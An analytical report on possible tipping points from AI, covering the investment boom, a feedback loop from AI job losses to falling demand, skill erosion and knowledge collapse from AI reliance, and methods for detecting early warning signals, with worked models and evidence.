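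Investment figures cannot show which kind of boom is under way, because investors would also build quickly if their high expectations were correct. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) derive scenarios in which AI adds 5 to 58 percentage points to cumulative economic growth by 2030. Interest rates don't help much either. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the rate on safe assets rises by about half a percentage point, and rates also rise during the build-up in Caballero's model. The lower rate that would distinguish his high state comes only afterwards. Caballero cites a finding by Andrews and Farboodi (2025) that long-term US government bond yields fall around major AI model releases. This fits an expectation of lower future rates but could have other causes.

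A brief fall in share prices provided something closer to a test. After the companies reported their third-quarter results, they lost almost $900 billion of market value, and Alphabet's shares fell by 13 per cent, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. In Caballero's equation, a lower price slows investment at once, but the companies still planned to spend more in the fourth quarter than in the third. Since they order chips and buildings long in advance, a few weeks of lower prices prove little. Several years of low valuations would be more informative. If companies kept replacing worn-out chips throughout those years, and earned enough from outside customers to pay for them, the capital would have remained after the optimism ended. But this could also happen in an economy with a single stable state if AI had become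 more productive.

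## Whether job losses from AI could set off a fall in demand

Caballero's model has no unemployment, but other economists have modelled a loop in which job losses from AI reduce demand. Firms replace workers with AI, the workers lose their wages and spend less, sales fall, and firms cut costs by replacing more workers. Public debate about this loop grew in February 2026, when the investment research firm Citrini Research published Alap Shah's scenario *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

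Each link is plausible, but the loop gain would stay below 1 if most laid-off workers soon found similar jobs or if other people's spending replaced theirs.

### Why firms might not hold back

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why firms might keep laying off workers even if they can see that they will lose customers as a result. In their model, identical firms compete in one industry, and each chooses what share of its workers to replace.

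Suppose a worker costs 1 and AI does the same work for 0.30, which saves 0.70. Laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each replaced worker therefore costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 in sales. If seven firms share the market equally, the firm that replaced the worker loses only a seventh of that, or 0.05, and its six rivals lose the rest.

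Some work is harder to hand over to AI than other work, so the cost of integrating AI rises as a firm automates more. A firm stops when this cost uses up the remaining gain:

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

α is the share of workers replaced, s is the saving per worker, ℓ is the industry's lost sales per worker, N is the number of firms, and k is how steeply the integration cost rises. Firms acting together would count the whole loss and choose α = (s − ℓ)/k. With k = 1, the example gives these results.

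| | No automation | Seven firms acting together | Seven firms competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers replaced | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Change in profit per original worker (wage = 1) | 0 | +0.061 | +0.016 |
| Workers' total income | 100 | 75.5 | 54.5 |

Competition leaves both owners and workers worse off than joint restraint would. But replacing 65 per cent is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, so every firm has a reason to break an agreement to stop at 35 per cent. A monopolist would choose 35 per cent without any agreement because it bears the whole loss in demand. More productive AI widens the gap between these two levels, because each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when all of them try.

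The model has a single, inefficient outcome rather than two stable states, but it can still produce a jump. If integrating AI cost nothing, firms would replace no workers while the saving was below 5 per cent of the wage, and all of them once it was above. A fall in the price of AI from 96 to 94 per cent of the wage would then take the industry from no automation to full automation. Firms in the model would choose human workers again if the price returned to 96 per cent, so there is no hysteresis, although on a chart the jump would look like a tipping point between stable states.

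The model also leaves out the half of the proposed loop in which weak sales lead to more automation. It covers a single period, and the share of workers a firm replaces does not depend on its total sales. Output does not fall either, because each firm produces the same amount with people or with AI, and the price drops until everything sells. The model therefore gives a good reason why firms might automate too much, but it does not show that this would cause a slump.

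### Which policies help depends on the problem

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge policies by whether they bring automation down to the level that firms would choose together.

| Policy | Effect on excess automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or wage insurance | Reduces it | Laid-off workers recover more of their income |
| Profit shares for workers | Reduces it | Some of the profits return as spending |
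| Agreements among firms | Little or none | Members gain by breaking them |
| Universal basic income | None | A firm's sales rise equally whether or not it automates |
| Tax on profits | None | The most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it |
| Tax on each automated task | Removes it | The firm pays for the sales its rivals lose |

In the example, the right tax is 0.30 per replaced worker, the part of the loss that falls on rivals. The government would have to measure automation in each firm, and firms might move the work abroad. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, each firm would receive only a seventh of the extra spending, so firms would automate too little rather than too much.

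A government worried about a slump would need a different ranking. Basic income raises total spending in the same model, even though it does not change a firm's incentive to automate. The table is therefore not a reason to reject basic income as a way to support demand.

### A model with a runaway

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, adds the missing link from weak sales back to automation. The model follows the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers:

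yearly change in labour share = new tasks − direct replacement − β × sales shortfall

New tasks are work that AI creates for people, such as checking its output. The shortfall is the percentage by which sales fall below what firms expected, and β measures how strongly firms respond to it by replacing workers.

There are three possible patterns. If new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones, the labour share holds or rises. If replacement is faster but AI improves slowly enough, the labour share falls to a new, lower level and stays there. Above a critical rate of AI improvement, the labour share falls all the way to zero unless the government intervenes. Chen gives that critical rate as

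g* = f′ × (1 − βc)/(βc) × [1 + ρ/(d × f′)]

where c is the share of wages that workers spend, f′ is how strongly faster AI progress increases direct replacement, d is the share of automatable tasks that firms actually automate, and ρ is the rate at which new tasks appear. More new tasks raise the threshold.

This threshold determines whether the decline stops, much as the sum of elasticities determines whether AI research slows or accelerates. A runaway decline has no second stable state.

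The threshold is too unreliable to use as a warning. Chen's values put it at about 0.45, or AI capability growth of 45 per cent a year, yet Chen describes a simulation with 40 per cent growth as explosive. The proof in the main text does not support the formula either, because with the same values its stability calculation implies that small disturbances die out no matter how fast AI improves.

We can estimate the strength of the feedback from Chen's equations. If the labour share falls by 10 percentage points, consumption falls by 7 per cent of output, because workers in the model spend 85 per cent of their income and owners spend 15 per cent. With β at 0.30, firms then push the labour share down by another 2.1 points a year, but only until they come to expect the lower sales. If that takes a year, the loop gain is about 0.2, and the original 10-point fall grows to less than 13. For the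 gain to reach 1, firms would have to keep expecting the old level of sales for nearly five years. Chen acknowledges that owners really spend 30 to 40 per cent of their income, which weakens the feedback further.

Debt could make a fall in demand worse. In Chen's example, a borrower who earns 1.5 times the payments due on a loan has a 2.1 per cent chance of default. A permanent 20 per cent loss of income raises that chance to 18 per cent, and a 30 per cent loss raises it to 40 per cent. Lenders who lose money on defaults may lend less to everyone, including people whose jobs are safe. For this to happen, many borrowers would have to suffer large, lasting losses of income at the same time and have little chance to renegotiate their loans.

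Chen presents the model as a stress test, not a forecast. In the model, when AI capability grows by 20 per cent a year, consumption falls by 5 to 12 per cent over a decade (actual consumption fell by 5 per cent in the recession of 2007–2009). In 2,000 simulations with randomly varied assumptions, new tasks typically absorbed the displaced workers, but about 14 per cent of the simulations produced a demand shortfall of more than 30 per cent. That share depends on the ranges Chen chose for the assumptions, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

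### What could break the loop

If AI makes goods cheaper, lower prices could make up for lower wages. But firms may keep the savings as profit, and households spend heavily on housing, health care and education, where AI may cut costs less. Debts also do not shrink when prices fall. Suppose a worker earns 100 and pays 30 on a mortgage. If pay and prices both fall by 10 per cent, the worker has 60 left after the mortgage, which buys about 5 per cent less than the original 70 did.

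Owners of capital also spend and invest. In the seven-firm example, if owners spent half their profits on the industry's products, each firm would replace 61 per cent of its workers instead of 65, still far above the joint optimum of 35. The example leaves out investment. Owners' savings can pay for new buildings and machines (the link on which Caballero's model depends), and building them creates jobs. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that US data-centre construction reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double that of a year earlier. Construction firms had added 95,000 jobs by then, after losing 4,000 in 2025. Investment would no longer offset job losses in this way if the boom ended while firms were still replacing workers.

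New tasks have historically roughly offset the jobs lost to automation, but they may arrive late. *AI and the Two Margins of Work: Why Job Losses Show Up Before Job Creation* (2026) examines how successive generations of new US firms have added employment since 1978. If job losses come first, early figures will make AI's lasting effect on employment look worse than it is. Spending could still fall before the new jobs arrive, which is the period that matters for this loop.

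Governments and central banks can support demand during that period. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, agree that AI could cause a slump by moving income away from workers, who spend a larger share of it. They find that lower interest rates can turn the slump into a boom, although in the short run AI makes it harder to keep both inflation and unemployment low. Chen estimates that existing unemployment benefits respond almost immediately and a central bank can act within weeks or months, while new transfer programmes take one to three years and retraining takes three to ten.

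In December 2026 the US central bank had plenty of room to cut interest rates if demand fell. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that observers expected it to raise its main rate to about 4.1 per cent, because inflation was above the 2 per cent target and getting worse. The bank was not treating weak demand as its main problem, but demand was not necessarily healthy, since scarce supplies can also cause inflation.

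### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of job losses. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, following the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared their employment since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

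Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the 40 per cent of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample rose by 6 per cent.

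The gap came from reduced hiring, not from more young workers losing or leaving their jobs. Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where they mainly used it to assist their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior staff.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The difference halved to 9 points when they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates. After they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, an estimate too uncertain to rule out zero. Education may explain the gap instead of AI, or it may be part of how AI has its effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. Some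 differences between exposed and other occupations also began before ChatGPT's release, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

The Harvard economist David Deming blames remote work for the fall in junior hiring, which he says began about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). An analysis by the New York Fed also found that firms were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young workers. However, allowing for remote work only reduces the gap in the payroll data from 18 points to 15. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, notes that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. This suggests that a general hiring slowdown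 explains at least part of the problem.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the lost wages would be too small to start a general fall in demand. The exposed occupations employed 57 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, so the 21-point difference in growth amounts to about 12 per cent of that age group's jobs. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the missing jobs are less than 1.2 per cent of the sample's jobs, and a smaller share of its wages because young workers earn less. The missing jobs may do more damage by preventing young workers from learning skills.

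A wider fall in pay would affect demand more. Chen compared 22 broad occupation groups and found that pay grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those more exposed to AI, with no clear difference in employment. But pay in the exposed groups was already growing more slowly between 2015 and 2019, and the further slowdown could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found a change in employment but not in basic pay.

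### The whole labour market

US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month but added an average of 70,000 a month during the year, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025. Layoffs were historically low.

The fall in unemployment overstates the improvement. The labour force, which includes only people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about 1.04 million over the year, as IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports. The number of unemployed fell by about 0.9 million, so by this measure roughly as many people had jobs as a year before. Economists point to retirement and tighter immigration as reasons for the smaller labour force. If AI had driven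 many people to give up looking for work, the number who want a job but aren't looking should have risen, but in November it fell by 547,000.

Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year, the smallest increase in almost six years. Inflation was above 2 per cent, so workers' purchasing power was growing slowly at best. Slow pay growth could reflect the early stages of the loop, but it could also have many other causes.

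### What the loop would look like in data

All three links would have to appear, in order.

| Link | What would show it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI reduces total wages | Lower employment or pay in exposed jobs at all ages, without equal gains elsewhere | A gap in employment for young workers only, with a disputed cause |
| Lower wages reduce total spending | Affected households spend less, and neither lower prices nor other spending makes up for it | No sign of a general shortage of demand |
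| Weaker sales lead to more automation | Firms that lose sales for reasons unrelated to AI then replace more workers with it than similar firms do | Not measured in any of these studies |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect profits to fall during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competitors. Chen expects spending to fall first among the best-paid fifth of households, who account for 47 to 65 per cent of US consumer spending and often work in jobs exposed to AI. Chen would largely abandon the crisis scenario if, by 2028, pay in exposed occupations had kept up with the average, new kinds of work had appeared as fast as in past waves of automation, prices had fallen by more than wages, and loan defaults had not risen in exposed sectors.

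An ordinary recession, or the end of the data-centre boom, would also bring layoffs and weaker spending. The third link would distinguish this loop from both. Even with that link, job losses would keep growing only if the loop's gain were above 1. A second stable state would also require that two economies with equally good and equally cheap AI remain at different levels of employment only because one had been through the slump.

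## How AI use and human skill can lock each other in

Workers can lose skills without losing their jobs. If AI does the tasks they used to practise, they may get worse at doing them alone, which gives them more reason to use AI. Several models of AI and skill have two stable states, so the same people with the same AI could end up either skilled and independent or unskilled and reliant on AI, depending on their past. Most models of AI research and falling demand have thresholds but no second stable state.

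### The loop between use and skill

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, describe a population whose members repeatedly do a task, such as writing a text or computer code, either alone or with AI. In a simple version of the model,

value of working alone = s

value of working with AI = b − cx

Here s is a person's unaided skill, from 0 to 1, and x is the share of people who use AI. b is the benefit of AI to its first user, and c is how much of that benefit disappears when everyone uses AI. The benefit shrinks because work done with similar tools tends to look alike, which makes each piece less valuable where originality counts.

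Skill moves towards 1 while a person works alone and towards 0 while they use AI, though in the general model the floor can be above 0. From time to time, each person compares results with someone chosen at random and is more likely to copy the other's method if it did better.

If a share x of the population uses AI for long enough, average skill settles at 1 − x. The average advantage of using AI is then

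b − cx − (1 − x) = b − 1 + (1 − c)x

Suppose b is 0.6 and c is 0.25. When nobody uses AI, it is worth 0.4 less than skilled work, so people have no reason to start. When everyone uses it, its value drops to 0.35, but unaided work is worth nothing, so people have no reason to stop. The two methods are equally good when about 53 per cent of people use AI, which is the threshold between the two stable states. If c were above 1, the loss of originality would outweigh the loss of skill, and the population would have only one stable state.

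Frigerio and colleagues also let people occasionally switch at random, so neither method dies out. Solving their equation with c = 0.25 and a low rate of random switching gives the following shares of AI users.

| Benefit of AI (b) | Low-use state | Threshold | High-use state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 0.35 | 0.3% | 89% | 98% |
| 0.60 | 0.5% | 53% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 2.4% | 11% | 99.7% |
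| 0.95 | none | none | 99.7% |

If b rises slowly from 0.3, no more than about 5 per cent of people use AI until b reaches 0.925. The low-use state then disappears in a fold, use jumps to over 99 per cent, and average skill falls from about 0.95 to almost zero. If b falls again, nearly everyone keeps using AI until the other fold, at 0.325. (The shares are this extreme partly because everyone in the model does the same task. With a different crowding cost, the jump can start or end at partial use.)

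A temporary rise in AI's benefit can therefore have a permanent effect. Suppose low prices raise b from 0.6 to 0.95 for long enough that most people switch to AI and lose their skill. When b returns to 0.6, they keep using AI because anyone who stopped would at first produce almost nothing. Each person's work is now worth about 0.35 instead of nearly 1.

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, used a closely related model to test how long such a rise must last to keep AI use high afterwards. He simulated 10,000 people and temporarily raised b from 0.6 to 1.2. Assuming people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, a 15-week rise had no lasting effect in any of 20 runs. Use stayed high in 30 per cent of runs after a 16-week rise, and in all of them after a 17-week rise.

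As in the worked equation, the jump can come well after the fold. In Lambiotte's simulations, the low-use state disappears at b = 0.82. But if b rises from 0.1 to 1.2 in about two years, AI use doesn't reach half the population until b is 1.11, because the small group of early users needs time to grow.

### What makes the change reversible

People who still work alone are usually more skilled than average, because they keep practising. Their good results give others a reason to copy them, which weakens the loop. The size of this effect depends on how fast skills change compared with how often people switch methods. When the two rates are about equal, Frigerio and colleagues put the folds at 0.79 and 0.96 instead of 0.325 and 0.925, so a much smaller fall in b would bring people back. When skills change nearly three times as fast as people switch, the second stable state disappears.

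However, the same conditions divide the population. Most people have similar skills if they switch often, but if they rarely switch, some become experts and others lose almost all their skill, although average skill may be the same in both cases.

Lambiotte calculates separately when experts would take up AI and when AI users would go back to working alone. Without random switching or any loss of originality, experts take up AI only if b is above 1, so that AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work. A return to working alone depends on the few people who give up AI while everyone else still uses it. They start with almost no skill and improve with practice, but they may go back to AI before they are good enough for others to copy. In Lambiotte's main example, enough of them succeed only if b is below 0.32. If people relearn twice as fast, that figure rises to 0.49.

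How fast AI users lose skill does not affect either figure, because experts have lost none and long-term users have already lost all of theirs. But while both states exist, faster skill loss makes a population tip more easily. With b at 0.6, the threshold is 71 per cent of people using AI if skill erodes slowly, and 48 per cent if it erodes four times as fast.

The outcome also depends on who has the remaining skill. Lambiotte simulated populations that started with 70 per cent of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. When enough of the people working without AI were skilled, others copied them and the whole population gave up AI. But if most of the skill belonged to AI users, they lost it and everyone ended up using AI. A survey of AI use and average skill at the start would have given the same results in both cases.

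The two models differ on how much it would help to design AI tools that keep users practising, for example by giving hints instead of answers. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, such tools raise the floor below which skill cannot fall. In the example with c = 0.25, a floor of about 0.73 would remove the second stable state. In Lambiotte's model, these tools only slow the decline towards zero, so a temporary rise in b would have to last longer to have a permanent effect, but the two figures for taking up and giving up AI would stay the same. To test which model is right, researchers would have to follow users long enough to see whether their unaided skill levels off.

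### When shared knowledge runs down

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a loop in which AI reduces what a community knows, even though each person benefits from using it. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. People who study a problem learn about their own case and also add a little to general knowledge. For example, a programmer who fixes a rare bug may post the solution on a public forum. The post mostly helps strangers, so programmers have little reason to consider its value when deciding how much effort to put in.

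In this model, AI gives advice on specific cases but adds nothing to general knowledge. The better the advice, the less people gain from studying the problem themselves. As they study less, general knowledge falls behind a changing world. Specific knowledge is of little use without general knowledge, so people gain even less from studying.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. In the model, if little general knowledge is left and the amount halves, the reward for effort falls by about 29 per cent. But maintaining half as much knowledge takes only a quarter as much effort, so the decline continues only if people cut their effort by more than three-quarters. For small changes, effort has to fall by more than 4 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in its reward for the decline to continue.

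If people respond strongly enough, a community can have two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI raises the threshold between them, and above a certain accuracy the high-knowledge state disappears. If people respond less strongly, perhaps because their profession requires regular training, AI reduces general knowledge but does not eliminate it.

The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a policy for this model that temporarily bans AI agents and then permanently limits their accuracy. The ban comes first because of hysteresis, which means that once general knowledge has fallen below the threshold, a limit on accuracy may not be enough to restore it. A ban lowers the threshold, which can allow knowledge to recover before AI returns.

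In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object that this policy is politically unrealistic and that Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate how strongly people reduce their effort. The main version of the model also assumes that AI cannot produce general knowledge, although AI has already helped scientists design proteins. In an extension where AI does produce some, the low state still exists but retains some knowledge.

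In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the assumption that generations are identical and do not overlap. She argues that including overlap would change the results on stability. People who learned their trade before AI could teach others for decades. This would at least slow a collapse, but it could prevent one only if younger people still had enough reason to learn.

### Settling for superficial use

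Organisations can also get stuck using AI too superficially. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors who can reject an AI tool, use it for their own convenience, or reorganise their work around it. The main example is software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. A single doctor who uses it saves time. The clinic could see more patients if the booking system and support staff changed too, but that would happen only if enough doctors changed their schedules.

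In an invented example, convenient use gives a doctor a net benefit of 3. Reorganising alone leaves the doctor 2 worse off, but once enough colleagues have also reorganised, each of them has a net benefit of 6.

| | Doctor uses the tool for convenience | Doctor reorganises |
|---|---|---|
| Few colleagues have reorganised | 3 | −2 |
| Most colleagues have reorganised | 3 | 6 |

Both situations are stable because each doctor does best by doing what most colleagues do, whether that is using the tool for convenience or reorganising. The threshold between them is a shared gain of 5 out of a possible 8.

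Doctors may also doubt that their employer will share the gains. If they expect to receive 4 instead of 8, reorganising is worth only 2 even when everyone does it, so the better stable state disappears. Paying a few doctors to reorganise would then have no lasting effect unless the employer first gained the others' trust.

A failed attempt to reorganise can make the next one easier. Ercole assumes that the cost of reorganising falls while enough doctors are doing it, and stays lower even if they later go back to their old schedules. If the cost fell by 2 in the example, the shared gain would only need to reach 3 to tip the clinic. But an attempt that involved too few doctors would not reduce the cost.

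Ercole uses the model to explain why hospitals often install AI without changing how they work, but he does not fit it to data. A simpler explanation for superficial use could be that reorganising would not be worthwhile even if everyone did it. To show that there is a trap, researchers would need to find similar clinics with the same tool, some of which reorganised after a temporary push and kept the new system when the push ended.

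### Evidence on lost skill

The link from AI use to weaker unaided performance has the best support. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that after the doctors had used AI in these examinations for 12 weeks, their unaided detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, was 21 per cent lower. If they had previously found adenomas in 30 of every 100 patients, they would now have found them in about 24.

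That is a large loss for experts in three months, but 19 doctors are a small group. Comparing rates before and after AI cannot easily rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients. The 21 per cent figure also does not show whether the loss would have continued or how quickly the doctors could have regained their skill. In Lambiotte's model, the speed of relearning determines whether a population can return to working without AI.

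Randomised experiments can more easily separate the effect of AI from other causes. In experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026), which Frigerio and colleagues describe, AI improved people's results in mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension while they had it, but could worsen their results afterwards, when they worked without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied students who practised with GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions. Park and colleagues report that these students scored 17 per cent lower in an exam taken without AI than students who had practised without GPT-4. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such drop.

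The students may have learned less rather than lost a skill they already had. Either would leave people more reliant on AI, but only a loss of existing skill matches the loop in these models. The results with hints show that the loss depends on how people use AI. Lira and colleagues (2026) even found that AI can improve writing skill while reducing effort.

There is much less evidence that losing skill makes people use AI more. Some studies have found that less skilled people gain the most from AI. For example, Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of customer-support workers in which the least experienced benefited most. This suggests that AI would become more attractive to people as their skills declined. But none of these studies followed people who had lost skill to see whether they then used AI more, so the full loop has not been observed.

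### Evidence on shared knowledge

Contributions to some public knowledge sites have fallen. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The decline has continued since. Acemoglu and colleagues report that Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on topics that ChatGPT covers well.

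The comparison with other sites and regions is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT caused much of the early fall on Stack Overflow. It is weaker evidence that programmers as a group know less. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same discussions may have moved to private chats or company sites. Programmers may also spend the time they save on harder problems and share those solutions. Even if shared knowledge did shrink, that would be only part of the loop, which also requires people to make less effort as a result.

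### Thresholds that rest on assumptions

No study has measured the threshold in any of these models. Frigerio and colleagues chose values that illustrate the two folds, and Lambiotte did not fit his model to data. Frigerio and colleagues propose testing part of their theory by recording how long people keep using AI and how quickly their unused skills fade, then checking whether the skill gap between AI users and other people is as large as the model predicts. This would test how skills come to differ within a population, but not whether the population has two stable states.

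The models also differ on what would happen if AI disappeared. In the models of Frigerio and colleagues and of Lambiotte, everyone would practise again and regain their skill. In Battu (2026), *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, people could remain low-skilled even without AI. Battu models the ability to solve unfamiliar problems and assumes that people with less of it gain less from each hour of practice. In his example, the high-skill state vanishes when exploratory work, such as diagnosing problems and testing ideas, falls below half of its maximum. This threshold comes from the assumption about practice. If people with little ability regained it fastest instead, they would recover smoothly.

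Park and colleagues give the most specific threshold. In their simulations, unaided human skill collapses once AI reaches about 85 per cent of expert performance. But they estimated how fast people forget from a single measurement in each of four fields, and almost any model with an adjustable rate could match one measurement. They also compared the model with school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet access in place of AI use. The fit was close, but it is little evidence about AI, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period.

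Park and colleagues score AI models by averaging four professional and academic benchmarks. By this measure, GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in March 2023 with 86 per cent, and GPT-4.1 reached 96 per cent in April 2025. In their simulations, AI at 95 per cent eventually reduces average human skill to less than a twentieth of its maximum. The losses among students and endoscopists were far smaller, but those studies lasted a few months at most.

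## Warning signs before a tipping point: the method and its limits

Without a measured threshold, a forecaster needs an indirect way to tell how near a tipping point is. Critical slowing down may provide one. As a system approaches a fold, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, and this changes its everyday fluctuations. In principle, an analyst can detect the change without knowing the system's equations or where its threshold is. A statistic meant to detect it is called an early warning signal.

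### Slower recovery and larger swings

In the worked equation, dx/dt = p + x − x³, suppose a small shock moves x slightly away from its low stable state. It returns at a speed proportional to its distance from that state. The speed per unit of distance is the recovery rate:

α = 3x² − 1

At p = 0 the low state is at x = −1, so α is 2. Near the fold it approaches zero.

Small shocks hit most real systems all the time. When recovery is slow, each shock arrives before the effects of earlier ones have faded, so x wanders further from its average. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) explains that if the shocks are random, independent and small, with strength σ, the variance of x (its average squared distance from the mean) is σ²/2α. Successive readings also become more alike. Their autocorrelation, the correlation between readings one time unit apart,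 is e^(−α).

| p | Recovery rate | Time to lose half of a disturbance | Variance (1 at p = 0) | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Few analysts would see the tenfold rise in variance in the last row, because shocks usually tip the system first. Suppose x typically strays by 0.05 at p = 0. The formula gives 0.16 at p = 0.38, but the unstable state is then only 0.11 away. If p took a few thousand time units to reach the fold, x would usually jump while p was between about 0.3 and 0.35, by which point the variance would have risen only two- to fourfold. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen call this a "race against the clock", because the analyst needs time to collect readings while the expected wait for a jump shrinks.

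The recovery rate can also give a rough estimate of where the fold is. Near a fold, the square of the rate falls in an almost straight line. In the worked equation, the squares at p = 0.2 and p = 0.3 are 1.74 and 0.73, and a line through them reaches zero at p = 0.373, close to the true value of 0.385. A line through the rates themselves reaches zero at p = 0.485, which is much too high.

Ashwin and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation on simulations of a very similar equation, some of which tipped and some of which did not. The method separated the two groups well shortly before the jump, but its skill dropped quickly when they predicted earlier or further ahead, even though the system was about as simple as possible.

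### How an analyst looks for the signal

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, describe the usual procedure. The analyst subtracts a smooth trend from the data to isolate the fluctuations, then calculates their variance and autocorrelation within a window, often half as long as the series. The analyst then moves the window forward one reading at a time and checks whether both statistics rise.

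Kendall's τ, a common measure of the rise, is the share of pairs of values in which the later one is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. In the sequence 1, 3, 2, 4, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 0.67. A steady rise gives 1, and a sequence with no overall direction gives about 0.

Each step of the method can hide a real signal or create a false one. The first four rows of the next table show the worked system as p rises from 0 to 0.38, with values calculated for very long series. In the last row, p stays at 0 and the only change is in a trend left in the data. That trend rises by one standard deviation of the fluctuations (their typical size) over an early window and by five over a late window.

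| How the analyst treats the data | Variance multiplies by | Autocorrelation between successive readings |
|---|---|---|
| One exact reading per time unit, trend fully removed | 10.5 | 0.14 to 0.83 |
| The same, but subtracting a five-reading moving average as the trend | 2.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| One reading every five time units | 10.5 | 0.00 to 0.39 |
| Readings with measurement error as large as the initial fluctuations | 5.8 | 0.07 to 0.76 |
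| A system that stays stable, with an accelerating trend left in | 2.8 | 0.20 to 0.72 |

The moving average hides most of the signal because it follows the slow wandering that the analyst is looking for. Infrequent readings weaken the autocorrelation because most disturbances fade before the next reading. Dakos and colleagues note that many sampling schemes space readings out to avoid autocorrelation. The problem in the last row particularly affects series such as investment or revenue, whose growth often accelerates. If the analyst removes too little of that growth, both warning signs will appear in a stable system.

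Window length involves a similar compromise. A long window blurs the rise by averaging over a period in which the system is changing, while a short one gives unreliable estimates. With 50 readings, one per time unit, the typical error in the variance is about 20 per cent at p = 0. By p = 0.38 it is about 46 per cent, because successive readings are so alike that 50 of them estimate the variance only as precisely as nine independent ones would. *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* (Brock and Carpenter, 2012) found the same pattern in simulations, where the indicators generally rose before a transition but also became much more uncertain.

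Finally, the analyst has to judge whether the rise could be due to chance. A standard significance test for τ would be misleading, because neighbouring windows share nearly all their readings and so their variances tend to drift up or down together even in a stable system. It is better to simulate many series that have constant stability but match the data in length, variance and autocorrelation, then put them through the same steps. If only 2 in 100 of these series produce a τ as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

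This comparison (a null model) rules out only the explanation it simulates. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, simulated a system with no tipping point whose fluctuations grew steadily. The average τ of its variance was 0.87, higher than in any of the simulated systems that were losing stability (0.68 to 0.84). Checking the autocorrelation, e^(−α), as well would help, because stronger shocks raise only the variance. But if the shocks also become more persistent, both rise.

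### Other signals and newer methods

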